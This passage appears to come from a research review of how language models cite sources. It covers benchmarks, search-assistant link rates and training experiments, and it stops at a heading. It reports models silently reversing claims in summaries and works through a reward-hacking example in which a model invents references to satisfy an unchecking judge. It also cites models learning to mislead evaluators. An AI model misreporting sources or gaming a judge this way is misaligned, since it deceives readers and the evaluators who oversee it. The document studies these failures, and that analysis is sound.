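In the main text, he describes the control as the same topics without a request for citations, but the appendix shows that the control prompts prohibited citations. The system prompt included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user prompt repeated the instruction.

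The zero result therefore shows that ten models can obey an instruction not to cite, so a user who doesn't want formal references can apparently prevent them by saying so. It doesn't show what the models do when the prompt leaves the choice to them. The post-trained open models in Naboulsi's study cited sources in most of their answers to a bare question, but he warns against drawing conclusions about closed or frontier models from his results.

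No published study appears to have counted citations in ordinary answers, without search, across the main commercial model families. A few studies come close, such as the test of nine chatbots on surgical questions, but several of those chatbots search the web.

*Sources of Truth* (2026) put ordinary mental-health questions to three models through developer interfaces. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, could choose whether to search, and searched for about half of 380 requests. The answers it wrote without searching averaged more than 1,300 characters, and none carried a citation. This is some evidence that a recent model often answers everyday questions without giving sources. However, the study counted only the source links that the interface attaches to an answer, so it would have missed a source mentioned in the text, such as "a 2019 trial found".

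Model families also seem to differ in how often they give a complete citation. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) let ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude choose among ten sources and examined the headlines the models attributed to those sources. ChatGPT gave 4,096 complete citations, Claude 1,805 and Gemini 344. More than 90% of each model's headlines fell into the lowest category of match with a real headline. Gemini therefore invented far fewer headlines, but those it gave were nearly as unreliable as the other models'. The models were answering a prompt about sources, so these counts don't show how often they cite sources unprompted.

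Naser's control could fill the gap if researchers removed the ban on citations from both prompts. The user prompt would then be a reasonable neutral question, asking the model to explain the key concepts, methods and developments in a topic. His 101 topics are all academic, so researchers would also have to add everyday subjects and relax his strict filter.

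## Citing when sources are supplied or searched for

When an assistant searches the web, its citations depend on both the model and the software around it, so a count of links reflects their combined effect.

### How a search assistant produces a citation

Some search assistants run a search for every question, while others let the model decide whether a question like "Why do onions make people cry?" needs one, as with gpt-5.4-mini in *Sources of Truth*. If the model doesn't search, the interface has no page to link to.

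After a search, a retrieval system selects pages or passages and adds them to the prompt, which limits what the model can cite. If the search returns only recipe blogs, the model has no good source to cite for the chemistry of onions.

The prompt also contains the developer's hidden instructions. These may require a number after every claim that relies on a page, or they may not mention citations at all. The model then writes its answer, and the interface turns any numbers into links. An interface can also remove a number that matches no page, or list every retrieved page below the answer whether or not the model used it.

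If only searched answers can carry a link, then

citing rate = s × c

where s is the share of questions for which the product searches, and c is the share of searched answers that show a link. As an invented example, suppose two companies build products on the same model. One searches for every question and tells the model to cite, and 95% of its answers show a link. The other searches for 10% of questions and gives no instruction about citing. Half of its searched answers show a link, so its citing rate is 5%. The model's training is identical in both products. A product that listed its search results under every answer would reach 100% even with a base model that never wrote a citation.

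To isolate the effect of training on how a search assistant cites sources, researchers would have to change only the checkpoint and keep the search, instructions and interface fixed. When they compare finished products, all four can differ at once.

### Link counts for commercial products

The marketing firm Superlines has published citation rates by product, but they are weak evidence. *Which LLM Has the Highest Citation Rate?* reports the share of answers with at least one external link among 223,350 answers from ten products, collected between December 2025 and January 2026. That share was 28.4% for Grok, 14.0% for Perplexity, 1.3% for ChatGPT and 0.3% for Claude.

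Superlines sells a service that tracks how AI products mention brands. The data are internal, and the article doesn't describe the questions. The article also says that Grok's rate is nearly three times ChatGPT's, but by its own figures Grok's rate is 22 times as high.

Some of Superlines' rates look too low. Two versions of Perplexity, a search product, gave references consistently in the test of nine chatbots on surgical questions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, normally come with links, but Superlines found links in only 1.6% of them. It may have missed links that the interface adds outside the text.

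If the counts are roughly right, citation rates depend heavily on the product. Google's AI Overviews, Gemini assistant and AI Mode all run on its Gemini models, but their rates were 1.6%, 4.7% and 11.7%. Superlines attributes Grok's high rate to searching the web for every question. If Grok does search every time, searching doesn't guarantee a citation, because about seven in ten of its answers had no link.

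### Choosing among supplied documents

Controlled tests avoid these problems by giving every model the same documents and the same instruction to cite. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models from five families this way with their CiteControl benchmark, which distinguishes failing to cite from failing to answer.

In their example, the question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the wrong date has failed to answer the question. If it gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup, the answer is correct but the citation is incomplete, because a reader also needs the first document to check that Kinshasa is the capital.

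CiteControl combines four sets of questions. In RepliQA, one document contains the answer word for word. BoolQ-M questions also need only one document, but the answer is "yes" or "no", so the model can't find the source by matching words. MuSiQue questions require linking two to four facts from different documents. NeoQA uses invented news articles, and its questions require either linking two facts or working out the time between two events.

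If E is the set of documents a question requires and C is the set of the first k documents the model cites, the score for that question is

recall = |E ∩ C| / |E|

The limit k stops a model from scoring well by citing all 20 documents. Buchmann and Gurevych average this score over only the questions the model answered correctly. The table gives results for the largest model in each family, or the newest in OpenAI's case.

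| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 75.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On MuSiQue, the same models cited between 44% and 87% of the necessary documents. They tended to cite the document that contained the answer and leave out those for earlier steps in the chain, as in the Kinshasa example. Models that add references from memory too readily may therefore still cite too few of the documents they are given.

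Size doesn't fully explain the differences between families. Within Qwen3, the MuSiQue score rose from 40.9% at 1.7 billion parameters to 76.1% at 32 billion. But Llama 3.3 70B scored below both the much smaller Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B (54.3%). Either post-training or pretraining could be responsible. The Qwen and OpenAI models were also the only ones that reasoned before they answered.

Scoring only correct answers means that each model is evaluated on a different set of questions. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.0% on MuSiQue, above Llama 3.3 70B, but it answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly, so its score is based on about 27 questions. A model may also have been able to answer a question without the documents. Contrary to their expectation, Buchmann and Gurevych found that models cited better on MuSiQue questions whose content was likely to be in the models' training data.

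CiteControl's results don't include base models, so they can't show what post-training changed. Adding base models would be fairly easy, because every prompt includes three worked examples, which would also help a base model answer. Running the Tülu 3 checkpoints through CiteControl would show whether post-training makes models better at choosing sources.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can also write the answer first and look for sources later. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches using four methods for each, ranging from a plain prompt to systems that search and then check their citations. Seven of the eight methods used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

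They report two main measures. Correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, and coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. The table gives their main results for four datasets: questions with short documents (ALCE), questions with long documents (LongBench-Cite), sentences from scientific papers (REASONS) and factual claims to verify (FEVER).

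| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER | 94% | 75% | 27% | 74% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which citing while writing is more accurate and citing afterwards covers more. However, the trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures, and on the other two datasets the two methods were almost equally accurate.

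The FEVER result is also hard to interpret because the paper defines recall and coverage in nearly the same words. If they were the same measure, 27% coverage would limit correctness to 43% even with perfect precision, but the reported correctness is 94%. The two measures must therefore differ in a way that isn't clear from their definitions. For instance, correctness might leave out answers without citations.

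People who checked 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset also preferred the citations added afterwards. They judged 78% of those answers fully supported, against 69% when the model cited while writing. They found "hallucinated" citations in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second, but this label included any source outside the dataset's reference collection, so the figures don't measure how often the model cited works that don't exist.

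Search had a larger effect than citation timing in some of the tests. On FEVER, giving the model retrieved documents raised the correctness of citations made while writing from 27% to 77%. On LongBench-Cite, it raised coverage from 11% to 58%. The model's weights were the same with and without retrieval, so a search assistant can cite much better than its competitors even if its model learned to cite in the same way.

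Citations added after an answer is written depend even less on the model's habits, since a later step can attach sources to answers from a model that never cites. In CiteControl, a conventional search program given each MuSiQue question and its correct answer found 70.4% of the necessary documents, a larger share than 13 of the 18 models cited. But a source found this way can't show where the model got its answer.

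Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to identify sources using the model's attention values, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input as it writes. They tested six models on answering questions about scientific papers and summarizing government reports. For all six, one attention method found supporting passages at least five percentage points more often than the model's written citations did. On CiteControl, however, written citations worked better for the two larger Qwen models. Attention values can therefore sometimes contain information about sources that is missing from the written citations, and software can recover some of it without retraining the model.

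### When a model disagrees with its source

A model can also choose the right document and misreport what it says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) that alignment training makes models do this silently. They measured summaries rather than citations, but the same failure could lead a search assistant to link a sentence to a page that contradicts it.

The study used 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair follow the same template, written like an announcement of a large research study, and differ only in their central claim. In one pair, one document concludes that the Earth orbits the Sun and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth. The claims cover facts and mathematics, safety topics such as health misinformation and social bias, and contested questions on which a model should have no firm belief.

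Models from eight families, 22 checkpoints in all, summarised each document in one sentence. An automated judge counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Hedging, corrections, refusals and silent reversals all counted as unfaithful. The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = faithful share when the model agrees with the claim − faithful share when it disagrees

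All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 percentage points for a Tülu 3 8B checkpoint trained without safety data to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They faithfully summarised at least 94% of the documents they agreed with, so they could do the task. On contested questions the gap was close to zero.

| Series | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
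| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In the Tülu 3 series, the gap grew most at DPO, whereas most of the rise in the models' citing rate came at SFT. The two behaviors therefore probably don't share a single cause, although preference training seems to strengthen both.

#### Whether post-training causes the gap

The base models didn't write any summaries, so the gap at SFT may have existed before post-training. A base model that has learned that the Earth orbits the Sun might also tend to change a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

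Zahraei and colleagues included a base model only in an indirect test on OLMo 3 7B. They took summaries written by the final model, some faithful and some not, and scored each one under four checkpoints:

score = [log P(y|x) − log P(y)] / |y|

Here P(y|x) is the probability of the summary given the document, P(y) is its probability without the document, and |y| is its length. They then counted how often a faithful summary scored higher than an unfaithful one. This happened more often with the base model than with the final model on safety topics, but less often on the other topics. This suggests that post-training weakened faithfulness only on safety topics, but the base model was scoring another model's sentences and might have written quite different ones.

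A training experiment provides more direct evidence about safety data. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Tülu 3 data, once in full and once without the examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise showed safety behaviour. They replaced the removed examples with repeats of others to keep the amount of training the same.

| Training | Gap on safety topics | Gap on facts and mathematics | Overall gap |
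|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

The paper calls safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. But removing the safety data reduced that gap by less than a fifth after DPO, from 40.4 to 32.9 points. At SFT, the difference was 2.2 points, or only eight or nine of the 386 safety documents. Most of the gap must come from something else, unless the filter missed a lot of safety data. The filter did remove enough to cut the model's safety score after DPO from 80.1 to 48.4.

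The other DPO examples are an obvious possible cause. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that DPO pairs treat faithful summaries of false claims as the rejected answers. But when they tested Tülu 3's reward model, it scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics. It scored the unfaithful answer higher in most pairs (76.9%) only when the claim was a plain factual falsehood.

They also replaced the usual DPO pairs for Tülu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the ordinary DPO model and 6.3 for the SFT checkpoint that both started from, all under the same prompt. The new pairs therefore avoided most of the increase that the ordinary ones caused, but didn't make the model more even-handed than it was before DPO.

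#### How silent the changes are

The silent changes mentioned in the paper's title were much more common in some models than in others. When summarising safety documents it disagreed with, the DPO version of Tülu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% and refused to summarise in 46.6%. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what the document says.

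Under the judge's rules, phrases such as "according to the document" and "the passage states" count as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful. But these phrases name the source of a claim, as a citation does. A model that learned to attribute doubtful claims to their sources could score as less faithful on this test while becoming more useful to readers.

This affects the results on real text most. Seven models summarised 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit, and the judge called between 37% and 46% of the summaries unfaithful under the ordinary prompt. Most of the failures were hedging. Across this prompt and a second one that asked for reasoning first, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. "The post claims" is a natural way to summarise such a post, so the unfaithfulness rates probably overstate how often the models misled readers. The frequent silent reversals with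 the artificial documents may depend on those documents' confident research-announcement style.

Researchers could also use the four models trained with and without safety data to test how that data affects unprompted citing. These four models cover DPO as well as SFT, unlike the pair that Lambert and colleagues trained.

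## Training experiments that target citing directly

Researchers can test what makes a model cite by changing its training and measuring the result. Several teams have done this, though most wanted to build better citing systems rather than explain why ordinary assistants cite. Training could change how often a model cites, which statements it cites for, or how accurately it picks a source, but most of these experiments could affect only one or two of these.

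### Early systems that had to cite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple web browser. The model could search, follow links and save extracts from pages as references, and it had to save at least one before writing its answer. The researchers required references so that the people judging the answers would not have to research every claim themselves.

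The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Labelers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Their instructions emphasised relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references, and the labelers could rate separate aspects of an answer. However, the reward model was trained only on the overall verdict (better, worse or equally good), so it had no separate measure of whether the references supported the claims.

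In the best setup, the largest model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The researchers removed all references before the Reddit comparison, so the 69% doesn't measure whether people favour answers with references.

Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the wider evidence. Because the browser saves extracts from real pages, WebGPT can't easily invent sources the way a model citing from memory can, though it can still cherry-pick them.

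Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built a similar system at DeepMind, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, answers questions from Google search results and adds a supporting quote. The software restricts quotes to text that appears word for word in a retrieved page.

Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better of two answers. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict both kinds of judgment. It received the quote without the rest of the page, so it couldn't detect a quote that was misleading out of context.

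The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains short factual questions, and ELI5 contains Reddit users' requests for simple explanations.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

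Using the reward model to pick the best of many answers helped more than using it for training. The tests covered only 115 and 121 questions, which gives each figure a margin of error of six to eight points, so the gain from reinforcement learning alone is fairly uncertain.

GopherCite also suggests that a base model can cite supplied pages when a prompt shows it how, and that it needs little training to adopt the format. To create the demonstrations, Menick and colleagues gave the Gopher base model a few worked examples, had it answer many questions with quotes, and kept the answers that raters approved. On ELI5, 20.7% of the prompted base model's answers were plausible and supported. SFT raised this to 36.4% in only 60 training steps, after which the model copied quotes exactly about 75% of the time without help from the software.

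Neither system can show whether training makes a model cite more often, because both require a source for every answer. They do show that rewards can improve the match between an answer and its source, but that doesn't necessarily make the answer true. GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a page can support a false claim.

### Rewarding citations that the answer depends on

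WebGPT and GopherCite needed thousands of human judgments. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a score that the model can calculate on its own. The model answers a question about a long document whose sentences are numbered, and follows each statement with the numbers of the sentences it cites. A citation scores well if removing the cited sentences from the document makes the model less likely to write the same statement, and removing everything else leaves the statement about as likely as before.

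Let r be the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. Then:

- necessity = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)
- sufficiency = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)
- score = necessity + sufficiency = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

The probability given the whole document cancels out of the sum, so the score compares only how likely the statement is given the cited sentences alone and how likely it is without them.

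As an invented example, take a document with four sentences:

1. "Onions contain sulphur compounds."
2. "Cutting an onion releases a gas."
3. "The gas irritates the eyes."
4. "Onions keep best in a dry place."

The model writes, "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes." This statement has a probability of 0.20 when the whole document is in the prompt. The table compares four possible citations, using natural logarithms.

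| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.0 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| All four | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Citing sentences 2 and 3 scores much better than citing only sentence 3, which doesn't mention cutting. Sentence 4 scores badly because it is irrelevant. But citing the whole document scores best, since removing it leaves the model no text to base its answer on. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues discard any candidate that cites more than 384 tokens (words or parts of words), unless it is a single sentence.

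The score measures faithfulness (whether the model relied on the source) more directly than correctness. If the model can produce a fact without the source, removing the sentence that states it may barely change the answer, so even a correct citation could have a low necessity score.

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to cite from demonstrations. They first used the score without any further training. The model proposed ten citations for each statement, and they kept the one with the highest score. They then turned the results into preference pairs, in which both answers contained the same statements and differed only in their citations. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model, using data from about 2,000 questions.

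The results below are averages over five sets of tasks in the LongBench-Cite benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. F1 combines citation recall and precision into one score.

| Version | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations, no training | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| SimPO training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

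The total gain was 5.3 points, and the model could get 3.7 of those without changing its weights. It already produced better citations some of the time and could find them using the score. Training made these better citations more likely on the first try and hardly affected answer accuracy, which went from 69.6 to 69.8.

Demonstrations seem to have had a much larger effect than the reward. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B had a citation F1 of 19.7 when given one example in the prompt. LongCite-8B, trained with SFT on answers with citations, scored 54 points higher. The two models differ in other ways, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole gap. The demonstrations came from an automated process that used the commercial model GLM-4, so a small model seems to have learned to cite mostly by imitating a larger one.

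### How preference pairs can increase the amount cited

One SelfCite result bears directly on whether preference training could increase citing as a side effect. The preferred citations in the training pairs were slightly longer than the rejected ones. When Chuang and colleagues trained on these pairs without correcting the difference, the model learned to cite more text, and its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. It also became less accurate. On HotpotQA, the question set used for this comparison, precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9 and F1 from 64.1 to 60.5.

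They corrected the imbalance by adding random nearby sentences to a rejected citation whenever it was shorter than the preferred one. With this change, the average length after training was 105.7 tokens, precision rose to 82.3, and F1 rose to 71.5.

This experiment is close to the one needed to test the reward explanation, in which preferred and rejected answers would contain the same number of references. The score was meant to reward quality, but a small difference in how much the answers cited was enough to change the model's citation habits considerably. General DPO could have the same effect if the preferred answers happen to contain more references.

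Balancing the pairs didn't completely stop citations from getting longer. The average citation was 90.1 tokens long after training on 1,000 examples, 105.7 after 2,000, 134.1 after 4,000 and 195.2 after 8,000. F1 on HotpotQA was highest at 2,000 examples and had fallen almost back to its starting level by 8,000. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model drifts away from the answers in the training data and picks up the remaining biases in the pairs.

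However, LongCite-8B had already learned to attach citations to its statements. The experiment shows that preference pairs can make such a model cite more text for each statement, but not that an imbalance would make a model start citing in answers where it previously gave no source.

### Finding the right source

A program can also reward citations directly when the correct source is known. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, removed one citation from each, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to find the missing paper. The model could take up to five actions to search the Semantic Scholar index and inspect papers, and then had to select one of the papers it had found. The reward was 1 if it chose the paper cited in the original passage and 0 otherwise.

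For each passage, the model made eight attempts. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight attempts find the right paper, those two become more likely. If all eight fail, their scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from them.

Choi and colleagues trained on only 350 passages from papers published in 2024 and tested on 299 from 2025. None of the correct papers in the test appeared in the training data.

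| System | Correct paper found |
|---|---|
| Top result of a fixed search | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |

The gain from training was 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 14.5. All models except the fixed search used the same tools and prompts. Even without this training, Gemma 4 31B did better, so the result is mainly evidence about what the reward can add to a small model. Choi and colleagues didn't compare the training with SFT on successful searches, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

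The test is probably easier than finding sources in practice, because the researchers kept only passages for which a search based on the passage could find the missing paper. But a different paper counts as wrong even if it supports the claim equally well.

In the last stage of Tülu 3, the reward didn't depend on references, and the citing rate hardly changed. In AttriCite, the reward depended entirely on the citation, and citation accuracy improved. This suggests that reinforcement learning with a checkable reward can affect citing if developers include citations in the check. But every passage in AttriCite was missing a citation, so the model never had to decide whether to cite. It also couldn't invent a paper, because it had to select one from the search results.

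#### Learning sources by heart

A model that cites from memory needs to have learned which document a fact came from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to teach this in two stages. They first continued pretraining Qwen-2.5 models on documents with known titles. These were Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that the models couldn't have seen before. They then used instruction tuning, a form of SFT, to teach the models to cite documents by title in their answers.

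The study compared two ways of doing the first stage. In one, passive indexing, each document ends with its title. A model trained this way can often name the title after repeating the document's exact words, but struggles when its answer paraphrases the document or combines several facts.

Active indexing adds artificial questions and answers that link facts and titles in both directions. Suppose a document titled "Why Onions Sting" explains that a gas irritates the eyes. A question might ask what that document says about the gas, which teaches the model to recall facts from a title. Another example might explain in new words why cutting onions makes people cry and then cite "Why Onions Sting", so that the model learns to recall the title from a fact. Some of these examples combine facts from several documents and cite each one.

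Active indexing improved citation precision over passive indexing by up to 30.2 percentage points, with gains on every task for both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. Citations kept improving as the researchers added more artificial data, even at 16 times the size of the original documents.

Huang and colleagues also compared these models with GPT-4.1, which gave more correct answers but less reliable citations. GPT-4.1 hadn't had the same training on titles, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model cites better in general. But it does suggest that recalling a fact and recalling its source are separate abilities.

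In this experiment, the earlier stage taught the models which sources contained which facts, and instruction tuning then taught them to write citations. This fits the idea that ordinary assistants learn the format of references without learning the literature they refer to.

The experiment can't directly test whether active indexing also reduces fabrication. The software let the models write only titles from the known collection, so they couldn't fabricate citations. Removing this restriction would allow that test. The comparison also doesn't measure how training affects the citing rate, because models in both groups learned to include citations in their answers.

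### Which statements need a citation

Ando and Harada asked whether models agree with people about which statements need a source (cite-worthiness), and whether DPO can increase that agreement. In the other experiments, the model mostly doesn't make this decision itself.

#### What people chose

Ando and Harada took 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked for a problem. They grouped the editors' labels into eight categories, including vague wording, doubtful claims, technical jargon and medical content. They then paired sentences from different categories to make 3,000 pairs, and asked 402 people which sentence in a pair should have a citation. After they removed pairs containing text that wasn't a proper sentence, 2,596 remained.

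People most consistently wanted citations for medical sentences. They chose these over every other category, from 57.3% of the time against jargon to 75.9% against vague wording. Preferences between the other categories were all within nine points of an even split, and with roughly 93 pairs for each combination, differences of that size could easily be chance.

Only one person judged each pair. The researchers repeated some items to check that each person was consistent, but they didn't measure how often different people agreed. If people often disagree about which sentence needs a citation, even a perfect model of their average preference would score low.

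#### What models chose

Eleven models faced the same choices as people. They agreed with people between 50.0% (Llama 1B) and 62.7% (DeepSeek) of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 70B, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen Max were all within 1.5 points of DeepSeek. Larger models generally agreed with people more often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Ando and Harada then measured how often people and models chose three kinds of sentence. The table shows some of their results.

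| Who chose | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Small | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| Command R+ | 60.4% | 57.6% | 50.2% |

Every model except Llama 1B chose sentences tagged "citation needed" more often than people did. Llama 70B, an open model, exceeded the human rate by 27.4% in relative terms, and Claude, a closed model, by 19.5%. The figures for open and closed models are swapped in the paper's introduction. Ando and Harada think the models learned this preference from Wikipedia text in their training data, where the tag is common.

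That is plausible, but calling it a bias assumes that the 402 participants are the right standard. Wikipedia editors had already decided that these sentences needed sources, so the models' choices may match the editors' judgment. The group also includes sentences tagged as needing a medical citation, and a stronger preference for medical content could explain some of the difference.

Models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. Mistral Small was furthest below the human rate, by 22.6%, while GPT-5 and Claude almost matched it. For sentences with personal names, Llama 70B was 20.1% below the human rate. People chose those sentences only 51.7% of the time, barely more than half, although Ando and Harada describe names as something for which people typically demand citations. Several models showed a clearer tendency to choose the other sentence.

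If models learn from Wikipedia which statements need a source, part of their citing behaviour may come from pretraining. But the Llama and commercial models had all already been trained as assistants, so the results can't show when the models learned this. Testing a series of checkpoints on the same pairs would be a fairly easy way to find out.

#### What DPO changed

Ando and Harada trained five open models with DPO on about half of the pairs and tested them on 1,288 others. The table shows each model's agreement with people on all the pairs before training and the relative change on the test pairs afterwards.

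| Model | Agreement before DPO | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | +11.8% |
| Llama 3B | 56.3% | +9.1% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | −1.6% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | −0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | +9.7% |

On average, agreement rose by 5.76%. These are relative changes, so the 11.8% gain for Llama 1B means its agreement rose by about six percentage points, to roughly 56%. The gains for the two small Llama models and Mistral Large are probably too large to be chance. The losses for Llama 70B and Mistral Small are a point or less and could easily be noise. DPO therefore seems to have helped three models and done little for the other two, a more mixed result than the "consistent gains" the paper reports.

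Part of the improvement in Llama 1B may have little to do with citations. Ando and Harada note that small models often choose an option because of its position in the prompt. Llama 1B did no better than guessing before training, so training might simply have taught it to compare the two sentences.

The paper also claims that DPO can reduce Wikipedia's influence on the models' choices. But it reports only how often the trained models agreed with people in each category, not how often they still chose sentences tagged "citation needed", which would test this directly.

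The experiment tests where models would put a citation, not how often they cite, because exactly one sentence is preferred in every pair. The trained models also never wrote an answer in the experiment, so it is unclear whether their new preferences would affect the references they give. Having the models answer a few hundred ordinary questions before and after DPO would settle this and show whether the citing rate had changed.

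### Changing the general alignment data

All of these experiments trained models on citations or on judgments about them, so they can't show whether models learn to cite from training that has other aims. To test that, researchers would have to add or remove general alignment or safety data and then count citations, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

The closest design is in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a model to answer questions in accordance with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven experts spent about a year preparing 2,782 demonstrations and 5,386 preference pairs. The researchers then used the same general recipe to train three versions of a model based on Gemma 3 4B: one with none of the new data, one with the demonstrations, and one with both the demonstrations and the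 preference pairs.

Three experts compared the versions' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version had written each answer. They preferred the version with the new demonstrations in 51.3% of judgments and the original in 14.4%. In the rest, they called it a tie or said both had failed. Adding the preference pairs made no statistically significant difference.

The new demonstrations made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data, but the average answer grew from 152 to 340 words. The test questions covered many of the same subjects as the demonstrations, which may be why so few examples had such a large effect. Similarly, a small number of demonstrations with references might be enough to teach a model to cite sources on the subjects they cover, even if references are rare in the training data overall.

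Sencar and colleagues didn't count citations, though they told the experts to treat fabricated references as critical errors. Counting the references in the 450 answers would show whether this alignment data changed the citing rate, and looking them up would show whether it changed fabrication. To allow for the longer answers, the count would need both references per hundred words and the share of answers that cite anything. The training targets one particular set of values, so the result might not apply to general safety training.

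## What raters, reward models and developers' written standards favour

Researchers can also study the judgments that general post-training learns from, to see whether people and reward models prefer answers with references.

### How an invented reference could earn a reward

Naboulsi takes his definition of reward hacking (scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself) from Skalse and colleagues (2022).

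Suppose a judge gives one point to any answer with a reference, without looking it up. The goal is to lead readers to real sources, so by that measure a real reference is worth 1, no reference 0 and an invented one −1. A model answers 100 questions and can recall a real source for 30 of them.

| What the model does | Judge's score | Value towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only when it recalls a real source | 30 | 30 |
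| Always cites | 100 | 30 − 70 = −40 |

Training on the judge's score would teach the model to cite every time. If the judge looked up each reference and deducted a point for each invented one, the two scores would be 30 and −40, and training would teach the model to cite more sparingly.

The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, and Naboulsi doesn't claim that his models deceive anyone. He cites a related result by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead evaluators without being trained to. Whether models learn to do the same with citations depends on what the judges prefer and how often they check.

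### What people prefer

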